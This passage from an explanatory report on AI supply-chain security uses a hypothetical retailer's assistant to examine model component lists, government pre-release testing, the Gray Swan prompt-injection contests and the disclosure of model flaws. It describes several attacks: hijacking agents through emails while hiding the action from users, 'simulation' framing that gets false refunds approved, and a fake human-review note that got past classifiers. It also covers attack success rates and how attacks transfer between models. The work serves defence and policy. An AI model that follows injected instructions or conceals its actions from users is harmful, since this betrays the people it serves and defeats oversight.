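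Training data is a harder case because a developer may regard its choice of data as one of its main advantages. The G7's sensitivity field also covers whether a dataset contains copyright-protected material, and a developer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to leave that field blank. The developer could disclose only the dataset's hash, which would let an auditor later confirm which version the developer had used. But a buyer could not use that hash to check whether the dataset contained a particular poisoned page.

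The information is often not public at all. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate component lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The lists averaged 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored only 68.70. About 39% named a dataset. The lists averaged 19.51% on the part of the score that covers datasets, limitations, safety risks and similar documentation.

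Even the overall score is too generous. It includes 20 points for basic fields, such as a serial number and the version of the list's format, which every list contained. The tool also checks only whether a field is present, so a developer who named the wrong dataset would receive full credit. But the tool reads only public pages, and some developers may keep better records privately. A buyer with enough influence could ask for those records, but the retailer has no such influence over the volunteer who made a free copy.

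An entry marked "unknown" still has some value, because the retailer could respond by choosing a better documented model or giving the poorly documented one fewer permissions. But if poisoned data were later reported, the retailer could not use the entry to find out whether its model had been trained on that data.

### Inaccurate, outdated and unread lists

The components of conventional software should be easier to list, because package managers already record what they install. *Mind the Gap: How SBOM Specification Ambiguities Lead to Divergent Software Bills of Materials* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three popular tools on 2,050 projects written in JavaScript and 1,276 written in Rust. It compared each tool's output with the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package. The table shows the average share of those packages that each tool listed.

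| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen | 98.72% to 99.91% | 99.34% to 100% |

With 33% coverage, a list for a program with 300 packages would contain about 100 of them, so a search of the list would miss a randomly compromised package two times out of three. When a project had no lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced an empty list, which a careless reader could take to mean the program had no dependencies.

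The low figures may overstate what the tools miss, because the lockfiles also contain packages that developers use only for building and testing. A tool may leave these out on purpose, since customers never receive them. Prado and colleagues found that most of the disagreements came from systematic differences like this, including how tools name packages, and they want standards to settle the rules. But build tools also affect security, as LiteLLM's use of Trivy, one of the tools in this test, showed.

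Other details are often wrong too. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), every tool was less than 20% accurate at identifying a package's supplier and licence. Attackers might exploit such weaknesses. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes attacks that change what appears in the list by confusing a tool as it reads a project's files. A signature on the list would not reveal this, because it proves only who issued the list and that nobody has changed it since.

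These results do not fit well with CISA's statement that recipients can now expect the data in component lists to be accurate. Elsewhere in its guidance, CISA is more cautious and suggests that buyers analyse the finished software for components missing from the list. The retailer could also run two tools on the same software and investigate any differences, though both may miss the same package.

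A correct list can become outdated as soon as somebody updates a package. CISA and its partners want a new list for every release, which an automated build can produce with little extra work. This is harder for hosted services, which may change many times a day. CISA accepts that a new list for every change could overwhelm both provider and customer, and suggests that customers could instead request a snapshot when they need one. If the retailer rented its model, it would also want the provider to keep old snapshots, so that it could establish what the assistant was running on the day of an attack.

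There is much less evidence on whether anyone uses the lists. European law will soon require many suppliers to produce them, but a supplier can comply even if no customer opens the file. CISA reports growing adoption but does not give figures for how many recipients search their lists. Prado and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of the tools could generate lists, which shows that developers have focused on generation but provides little evidence of whether customers use the results.

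The G7 group also says that a list is not enough by itself and recommends connecting it to software that tracks vulnerabilities. The software can check every list against new reports each night, but someone has to be responsible for acting on a match. The retailer could test its arrangements by picking a package from a running server and asking staff to name every system that uses it. If that takes a week, the lists will be of little help against stolen passwords, which a thief can use within minutes.

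## Security testing shared by governments and developers

A component list can show which model the furniture retailer's assistant runs on, but testers have to attack that model to learn how easily a stranger could hijack it. The retailer could hire testers, but they would see only the finished assistant. CAISI and UK AISI sometimes get much greater access under agreements with the developers.

### From agreement to retest

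Neither institute can require a developer to hand over a model, so testing usually begins with a voluntary agreement on what the testers may see and how they will protect the developer's secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have had such agreements with the US centre, CAISI, since 2024. Both companies renegotiated their agreements in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware describes these five companies as all the major American developers, but that list omits Meta.

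The testers' access determines what they can learn. Testers who use the ordinary interface, with every safeguard running, see what a criminal would see. If the developer switches some safeguards off, testers can measure each layer separately. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attacks and the model itself resists 90% of the rest. Testers who see only the whole system measure a success rate of 0.5% and cannot tell how many attacks each layer stops. If a criminal later finds a way around the filter, the rate rises to 10%. Access to the model's weights would let testers search for attacks much faster, but developers are reluctant to hand over their most valuable asset.

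OpenAI described one such test in September 2025. CAISI staff had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which uses a browser and other tools on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws. By combining these flaws with an agent hijacking attack, they could take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the flaws privately to OpenAI, which said it fixed them within one business day. Testing only the model's answers would probably have missed the software flaws, and an ordinary security scan would have missed the hijacking.

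UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models without the usual refusals and unpublished details of its safeguards. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and it responded to some by making engineering fixes and to others by retraining its classifiers.

In an account from the same month, Anthropic said that government testers had got past an early version of the classifiers that screen conversations with Claude. In one attack, the testers added a false note saying that a person had already reviewed the text, and Anthropic patched that flaw. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges in a way that worked for many different requests. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards because blocking only that disguise would have left the underlying weakness in place.

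A retest should include new variations on the original attack, since a classifier can easily learn to recognise the exact text in a report. OpenAI and Anthropic sensibly left the attack texts out of their public accounts, but without them outsiders cannot check how well the repairs held.

### The 2025 competition

A small government team can try only a limited number of attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public competitions in which anyone can attack AI agents for prize money. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes the 2025 contest, in which participants submitted 1.8 million prompt injection attacks against 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of the attacks, or about 3.3%, made an agent break the rules of its deployment, for example by accessing data without permission or carrying out an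 illicit financial transaction.

Zou and colleagues collected the most effective attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke their rules for most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. Many attacks also worked on models and tasks other than the ones they were written for. Larger and more capable models were not much more robust, nor were models that used more computation to answer.

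### The 2026 competition, with hidden attacks

In a later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), participants had to hijack an agent and also keep the user from noticing. This condition matters in practice because a customer who sees an assistant do something odd can raise the alarm. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave it out of the summary.

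The contest ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. It covered 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second judge scored whether its final answer concealed the action. In the organiser's announcement, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) writes that an attack counted only if it met both conditions. But according to the paper, seven scenarios were scored only on the action and two only on the answer.

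The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%), followed by two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). The success rate was 4.8% against Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and 8.5%, the highest of all, against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although those two models scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge.

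These rates understate how often the agents did harm, because they count only harmful actions that also met the concealment test. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those met the test. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions met it, so attackers probably got it to act about four times as often as its reported rate of 0.5%. When a refund can't be reversed, the higher figure matters more to the retailer, because concealment matters more when someone could still undo the damage.

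The conditions also favoured the attackers in some ways, because they could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That claim seems too strong, because more skilled or better-paid attackers might have done better under the same rules.

The paper's co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic's models did best. But participants did not know which model they were attacking, and a program judged the harmful actions. Comparisons between models are also less certain because the organisers switched off extended reasoning in most models but left it on in three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they later tested Kimi K2 both ways, attacks worked 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

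### Reusing the attacks

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and tried each on all 13 models and two others. The results quantified the one-way pattern that CAISI had described. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

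A sample of 44 attacks is small, and some of them may be closely related. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all of which presented the situation to the agent as a simulation. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A developer that fixed the weakness behind this template could block many attacks at once, but other companies' models would remain exposed unless their developers also learned of the weakness.

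The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights. CAISI and UK AISI received all the data, so they can look for weaknesses that several companies share. The organisers published the scenarios, the judging software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed model.

Withholding part of the data also stops developers from training on the whole test. Gray Swan planned to keep the test current by holding further rounds every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models.

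### What persistence does to a low success rate

A success rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 500, this is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. The table applies the formula to four of the contest's rates.

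| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 1.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 4.8% (Kimi K2) | 39% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Halving a low success rate only doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. For an even chance of success, an attacker needs 139 attempts at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, and 277 at 0.25%. The formula also helps to explain the 2025 results. At 3.3% per attempt, it gives a 29% chance of success within 10 attempts and 97% within 100, which roughly fits the finding that most agents failed within 10 to 100 attempts.

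Real attempts are not independent, partly because some tasks are much harder to hijack than others. Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its score. If the other 24 were completely secure and participants had spread their attempts evenly, the success rate in the 13 would be about 1.4%. At that rate, an attacker who made 500 attempts on one of the 13 would almost certainly succeed at least once. If the scenario were instead chosen at random from all 37, the attacker's chance would be only 35%, because every attempt on a secure scenario would fail.

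The 24 unbroken scenarios were probably not all secure. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario. Even if 324 random attempts on a scenario all fail, the true success rate per attempt could plausibly be as high as 0.9%. If the contest's attempts are representative, a persistent attacker's chance of success is therefore likely between 35% and 92%.

Attackers also learn from an agent's responses. Participants could read a response and revise their text before submitting it for judging, and several models began to fail faster after someone found an effective approach. Resending a message is different from writing a new one, because repetition helps only if the message sometimes works. If a message works half the time, sending it twice gives a 75% chance of at least one success, but a message that never works will still fail after 500 tries. The formula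 also leaves out the defender's response. The retailer could block a sender after ten suspicious emails, though an attacker could send one email to each of 500 retailers that use the same model.

Dziemian adds that successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest. Participants may have found new weaknesses more slowly than that, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and a participant could score again by changing a few words in a successful attack.

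### DeepSeek and the question of neutrality

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so CAISI could test them without an agreement. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models in the comparison. CAISI later wrote that attackers could more easily trick DeepSeek's models into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away users' login details.

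The report soon became part of a political argument. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. CAISI had also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which has little to do with hijacking. Some developers of open models saw the report as an attack on DeepSeek's openness, which lets people study and repair its models in ways that hosted models don't allow.

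The 2026 contest provides a partial check on CAISI's main finding, because it compared more companies under one set of rules. Attackers beat DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced, which supports the finding, but they also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario. When Dziemian and colleagues reused the successful attacks, 51% worked on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, so the American and Chinese models were about equally vulnerable to them.

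CAISI compared DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model families were the more robust ones in the contest. The gap would probably have been smaller if the comparison had included a Google or Amazon model. DeepSeek's weakness seems real, but the evidence does not show that American models in general are safe from hijacking and Chinese ones are not. DeepSeek's weights are public, so an institute in another country could repeat the tests.

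Publication was also uneven. Testers report a cooperating developer's flaws privately, while DeepSeek's were public. Giving a developer time to fix flaws is reasonable, but readers who see only one side's failures may misjudge the other.

### Pre-release access under the June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It asks developers for early access to their most capable models. Among other things, it gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified way to measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross that threshold.

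The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days. The government and the developer can also choose the trusted partners together, so that operators of power grids or hospitals, for instance, have time to strengthen their defences. The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit. It also created a clearinghouse for software flaws.

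Reviews under the order concern attacks that people might carry out with AI. The tests measure offensive ability, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. A model could be poor at hacking and still obey every instruction hidden in an email, so the retailer would learn nothing useful from its score. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the reviews may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. The government could then also test for hijacking, but the order does not call for it.

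Thirty days should be enough for a serious hijacking test, since the 2026 contest took only three weeks. But a developer could not let hundreds of strangers attack an unreleased model without giving up most of the secrecy that the order provides for. Government testers would have to rely on a smaller group with security clearance, or on attacks saved from earlier contests. They would also need to finish early enough to retest the model after the developer repairs it.

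Little is publicly known about the results so far. The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

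By then, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right had asked the White House to release the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had shown it to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The government can reasonably keep its test questions secret, because developers could train models on them and criminals could learn from them. There seems to be less reason to keep small developers from knowing how to submit a model, who will have access to it or how long they will wait for an answer.

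The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order sets no deadlines for the government to reply, and that developers have little means of challenging a decision based on classified evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, since they already have secure buildings and do not depend on AI developers for money. This would add time and cost, but it could catch mistakes that nobody else can see.

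### Staff, secrecy and the next model

CAISI receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If each tester cost $250,000 a year, including equipment, the entire budget would pay for 40 people. They would have to test several companies' models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and hijacking, and each company releases new models every few months.

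Its leadership has also been unstable. One director lasted only days in April 2026, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the connection might bring the centre more influence and money. Either is possible, but outsiders could more easily tell if the centre still published its evaluations.

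The centre still publishes some material. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing, which the centre released with the NSA and CISA on 16 October. This guidance may help developers, but a company choosing between two models needs test results.

Voluntary testing depends on developers' goodwill, which can make testers cautious, because a developer that dislikes a report could offer less access next time or hand over the model too late for a proper test. The government can also damage that goodwill. Anthropic renewed its testing agreement in May 2026 during a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. A company in that position might reasonably hesitate to give another federal agency an unreleased model.

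Companies are also arranging more of the testing themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to use outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, and later promised to hire them by 31 December. Auditors may have more staff than CAISI and could work inside a company for longer. But the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. An auditor that wants its contract renewed also has some reason to soften its criticism.

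Even a thorough and honest test soon goes out of date. In the reuse experiment, attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google may well have made the newer model more robust, but part of the drop could also be because the attacks had all beaten models in the contest and nobody had yet tailored any to Gemini 3 Pro. A fair comparison would need a new contest, and Google might have another model ready by then.

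The retailer's own changes can also make a test result obsolete. A model that resisted hijacking in an email test may behave differently once the retailer adds a refund tool or a longer system prompt. The retailer could adapt the contest's public software and rerun the tests after each change, but it would have to write most of the attacks itself.

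## Reporting and repairing flaws

Anyone who finds a flaw needs to report it to someone who can repair it, preferably before criminals find it. The software industry usually does this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which works fairly well for the programs around an AI model but much less well for the model itself.

### A flaw in NVIDIA's NeMo

Unit 42 followed this procedure when it found that attackers could use a model's settings to run code through NeMo. It told NVIDIA privately and published the details only after NVIDIA had released a fix, so careful users could update before most attackers knew how to exploit the flaw.

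A finder who gets no answer from a vendor, or who finds a flaw that affects many vendors, can ask a coordinator for help. In the United States this is often the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* directs finders to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online platform where the finder, the coordinator and the vendors can work on a case privately. CERT/CC normally publishes the flaw after 45 days, whether or not the vendor has a patch. A deadline gives slow vendors a reason to act. Cline, for example, acted on the report about its coding assistant only after the finder made the flaw public.

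A confirmed flaw usually receives an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue. Scanners, news reports and component lists can then all refer to the same flaw. Vendors also publish a severity score from 0 to 10, often under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, version 3.1 adds two numbers and rounds up:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

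Ease of attack = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

*C*, *I* and *A* measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 at worst. A malicious model file could cause all three losses, which gives an impact of 5.87. The other four values depend on where the attacker must be, how complicated the attack is, what access it needs and whether a victim has to do something. Here a victim must load a file on their own machine, so the values are 0.55, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.62, and their product with 8.22 is 1.83. Adding this to the impact and rounding up gives 7.8, which counts as high. If an attacker could cause the same losses over a network without a victim's help, the score would be 9.8.

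The score doesn't reflect whether anyone is using the flaw, so CISA also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Sultan (2026) reports in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* that Verizon found organisations had completely fixed just 26% of the listed flaws detected on their systems. The security company Mandiant said in March 2026 that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

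### A flaw in a model's behaviour

Suppose a researcher finds that the furniture retailer's assistant approves a false refund when an email presents the situation as a simulation. The researcher reports this to the model's developer, whose engineers send the same email 20 times and see nothing wrong.

The researcher may still be right. If the attack works 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 attempts will all fail. The engineers would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. They would also need the retailer's system prompt and tools, because the email might be harmless without them.

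Checking a repair takes even more work. NVIDIA could show that NeMo no longer ran the dangerous settings, but a developer that retrains its model can only measure a lower attack success rate. The developer would need about 300 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. That result would apply only to the emails in the test, and an attacker might still succeed by rewording the message.

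Users may have no patched version to install. A company that hosts a model can change it without telling customers, who then cannot easily tell which version had the flaw. The developer of a downloadable model can publish new weights, but a retailer that fine-tuned the old ones for its assistant would have to repeat the fine-tuning and retest everything else the assistant does. A volunteer who made a quantised copy of the old weights may never hear of the problem.

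It may also be unclear which vendors to notify. In the 2026 hijacking contest, one participant's simulation template worked on nine models. Someone who found such a template outside a contest would have to contact each developer separately, and might not know every model it affected. If one developer repaired its model and published the template, attackers could use it against the other models. Software products can also share a flaw when they contain the same library. The library's maintainers can usually repair it once and let everyone install the new version, but the nine models have no shared file to repair.

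### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

Developers disagree on whether jailbreaks belong in this system. A jailbreak resembles a vulnerability because it defeats a restriction the developer imposed deliberately. But the user often gets only text, from an account they are entitled to use, and harms no other customer. Jailbreaks are also so numerous that giving each one a CVE identifier could make more urgent entries harder to find.

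American law could support either view. The statute that CISA relies on defines a security vulnerability as "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help defeat a security control. A model's tendency to follow instructions in strangers' emails seems to fit, since it can defeat the retailer's limit on refunds. It is harder to say whether a refusal to write something offensive is a security control. The statute also gives CISA authority over flaws relating to critical infrastructure, which would not obviously include a furniture shop's assistant.

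The most useful test of whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability is probably whether it gives someone access to another person's data, money or machines. EchoLeak met that test, and Microsoft gave it a CVE identifier even though customers had nothing to install. But the test would exclude a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, which could do far more damage than a false refund. Every affected developer still needs a way to learn about such a jailbreak, even if nobody calls it a vulnerability.

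### Flaw reports, legal protection and rewards

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a route, with standard AI flaw reports, developer programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The table shows what a report might contain, using the invented products from the retailer's component list.

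| Item | Flaw in a library | Flaw in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Product | ServeLib 0.8.2 | Oak-9B 2.0, with the date, system prompt and tools |
| Evidence | A file that triggers the flaw every time | Full conversations, including 190 failures in 200 attempts |
| Harm | Runs an attacker's code | Approves a false refund |
| Others affected | Programs that include ServeLib | Fine-tuned copies, and other models on which the attack works |
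| Proof of repair | The file no longer works in 0.8.3 | Success rate before and after, including on reworded attacks |

CVE records could hold much of this information if they allowed a range of dates instead of a version number and a success rate instead of a plain "fixed". MITRE's companion list of software weakness types has had an entry for this kind of prompt manipulation since 2024. People can use the entry to classify such flaws, but a developer cannot learn from it that its model has one.

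Researchers who test for jailbreaks also risk having a developer close their accounts or threaten to sue, because their testing looks much like an attempt to get the forbidden answer. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main American hacking law. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a test for offensive or biased answers may not count as security research. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask developers to promise legal protection and continued access to researchers who follow published rules. To make it harder for criminals to claim the same protection, developers could ask researchers to register first or to stop once they have enough evidence.

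Some developers already pay for reports. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for "universal" jailbreaks of their safeguards on biological weapons, meaning jailbreaks that work on many forbidden questions. OpenAI's participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such secrecy keeps a working jailbreak from criminals, but also from other developers whose models may have the same weakness. In October 2025 Google started a separate reward programme for AI products. It pays for hijacks that make a product take harmful actions, but not for jailbreaks that only change what a model writes. Google prefers people to report those through the product itself.

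A reward programme is of little use if nobody acts on the reports, as Katie Moussouris, a co-author of the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*. She cites the security company Mindgard's disclosure of a problem in the AI code editor Cursor as evidence that even well-funded companies with professionally managed programmes struggle with the process.

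### The July 2026 guidance

On 15 July 2026, CISA, the NSA and cybersecurity bodies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued advice on setting up a disclosure programme. The advice is for software manufacturers and online service providers, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

According to CPO Magazine, organisations should tell researchers which systems they may test and how, what proof a report needs, and where to send it, including when to go through a mediator such as CISA. They should promise a safe harbour, meaning researchers who act in good faith will not face action under hacking laws. They should also explain how long a finding must stay secret and whether the researcher will get credit.

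Both an AI developer and the retailer could adopt most of this advice with few changes. The retailer would need little more than a web page, a monitored mailbox and an employee with time to answer reports. The proof requirement would be the hardest part to adapt, because a rule that an attack must work every time would exclude most model flaws.

Moussouris objects that the guidance leaves out ISO/IEC 30111, the standard on how an organisation investigates and repairs a flaw after receiving a report. She co-wrote that standard, so she has a stake in it, but the criticism is fair. The Cline researcher had somewhere to send his report, and that was not enough to get anything repaired.

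### How Gold Eagle works

The day before the guidance appeared, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a national clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that people find using AI. It was not set up to collect flaws in AI systems.

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* reports that a coalition of companies used Anthropic's Mythos model to find some 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in a month. Volunteers who maintain open-source packages have to read many of the resulting reports, and different finders often report the same flaw.

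Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Companies take part voluntarily, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that nobody has to report anything. The government named no participating companies at the launch, though Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic had said it would join.

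At the launch, officials described VINCE as the intake point, where anyone could submit a flaw. CISA gave a slightly different account on 14 August. Gold Eagle is an additional channel for large volumes of AI-assisted reports, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. It checks the reports and removes duplicates, and reports that meet the disclosure programme's requirements become cases in VINCE. Ordinary reports should still go directly to VINCE, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

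After validation, a team of government and industry engineers decides which flaws matter most and works on repairs, according to a White House official cited in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official said the administrators were still building a way to distribute the findings without leaks. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. Vendors have to release the patches and their customers have to install them.

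### How far it covers AI systems

Much of the AI supply chain is ordinary software, so the Gold Eagle clearinghouse could help with it. If someone used a model to find a flaw in NeMo, LiteLLM or NVIDIA's container tools, the report would be as suitable for the clearinghouse as any other. Gold Eagle's emphasis on open-source code should suit AI developers, who depend heavily on it.

The simulated-refund email would not fit as easily. The order refers to software vulnerabilities and patches, and CISA's description is about sorting vulnerability reports. The broad legal definition might allow CISA to accept a report of hijacking, but the engineers would need the affected model, a way to measure success rates and a contact at each developer. CAISI has more of the relevant expertise because it tests models before release. A poisoned dataset or a backdoored model on a hub would fit even less well,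 since the remedy may be to remove the file rather than patch it.

It would make sense for Gold Eagle to pass such reports to CAISI under a shared case number. Otherwise, if a researcher reports a flaw like EchoLeak, which combined a hijacked model with a gap in a link filter, one office might repair the filter while nobody examines the model.

### The doubts in August

A month after the launch, security specialists told Cybersecurity Dive that they doubted how much Gold Eagle could do. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, said it was unnecessary because Congress had already given CISA this job, and that the government should rebuild CISA's staff and partnerships. Moussouris thought a well-run clearinghouse could be valuable, but said that the Treasury lacked the relationships it needed with researchers and that CERT/CC had too few analysts. Without more money,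 reports could wait for weeks or months.

Gold Eagle also overlaps with private programmes, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell. It can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expected most people to keep reporting to vendors first and to use the clearinghouse for flaws that need national coordination. He thought it would be more useful for telling people which patches to install, because the government knows more than most companies about what attackers are after.

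CISA's fact sheet came out four days before these criticisms, so it answers them only in part. In it, CISA said that Gold Eagle would supplement private work and that CISA was helping to run the clearinghouse, which partly meets the objection to the Treasury. A spokesman for the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs CERT/CC said that automation and AI would analyse and rank the reports before its staff saw them. Neither CISA nor the spokesman made clear whether CERT/CC would get more analysts.

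By late October the government expected far more reports. CISA official Jay Gazlay said Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. If 200,000 cases took two hours each, they would occupy about 220 analysts for a year. If software could safely set aside 95% of them, 11 analysts would be enough. But if 2,000 cases were serious and the software wrongly set aside 5% of those, 100 serious cases would go unread.

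Gazlay also said that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", because attackers cannot reach them or would gain little. This is true for any one organisation but harder to apply nationally. Moussouris notes that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's rules for ranking patches depend on the organisation applying them. A flaw in ServeLib might be trivial on an engineer's test machine but urgent on the retailer's public server.

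Repair is likely to remain the slowest step. Moussouris reports that vendors had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, or about 6%. She says the dashboard had been stuck at 27 fixes since 22 May, so both numbers may be out of date. Even if the true number of fixes were several times higher, most of the bugs would still be unpatched.

The government has given little evidence of Gold Eagle's results. The White House said in July that the platform had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. In October, Gazlay described what the platform was preparing to do. Moussouris had asked for a baseline, such as the average time to patch a flaw before and after the launch. Without one, it will be hard to tell whether Gold Eagle speeds up repairs or adds another place to send reports.

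### Agencies that also exploit flaws

The NSA advises on the clearinghouse and helped write the July guidance, but it also breaks into foreign computers. To do so, it can use zero-days, flaws the vendor does not yet know about. Once the vendor releases a patch, the agency gradually loses that access. Britain has a similar conflict because the National Cyber Security Centre, which also helped write the guidance, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. During President Trump's first term, IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now* reported that both the NSA and GCHQ kept some zero-days for offensive use.

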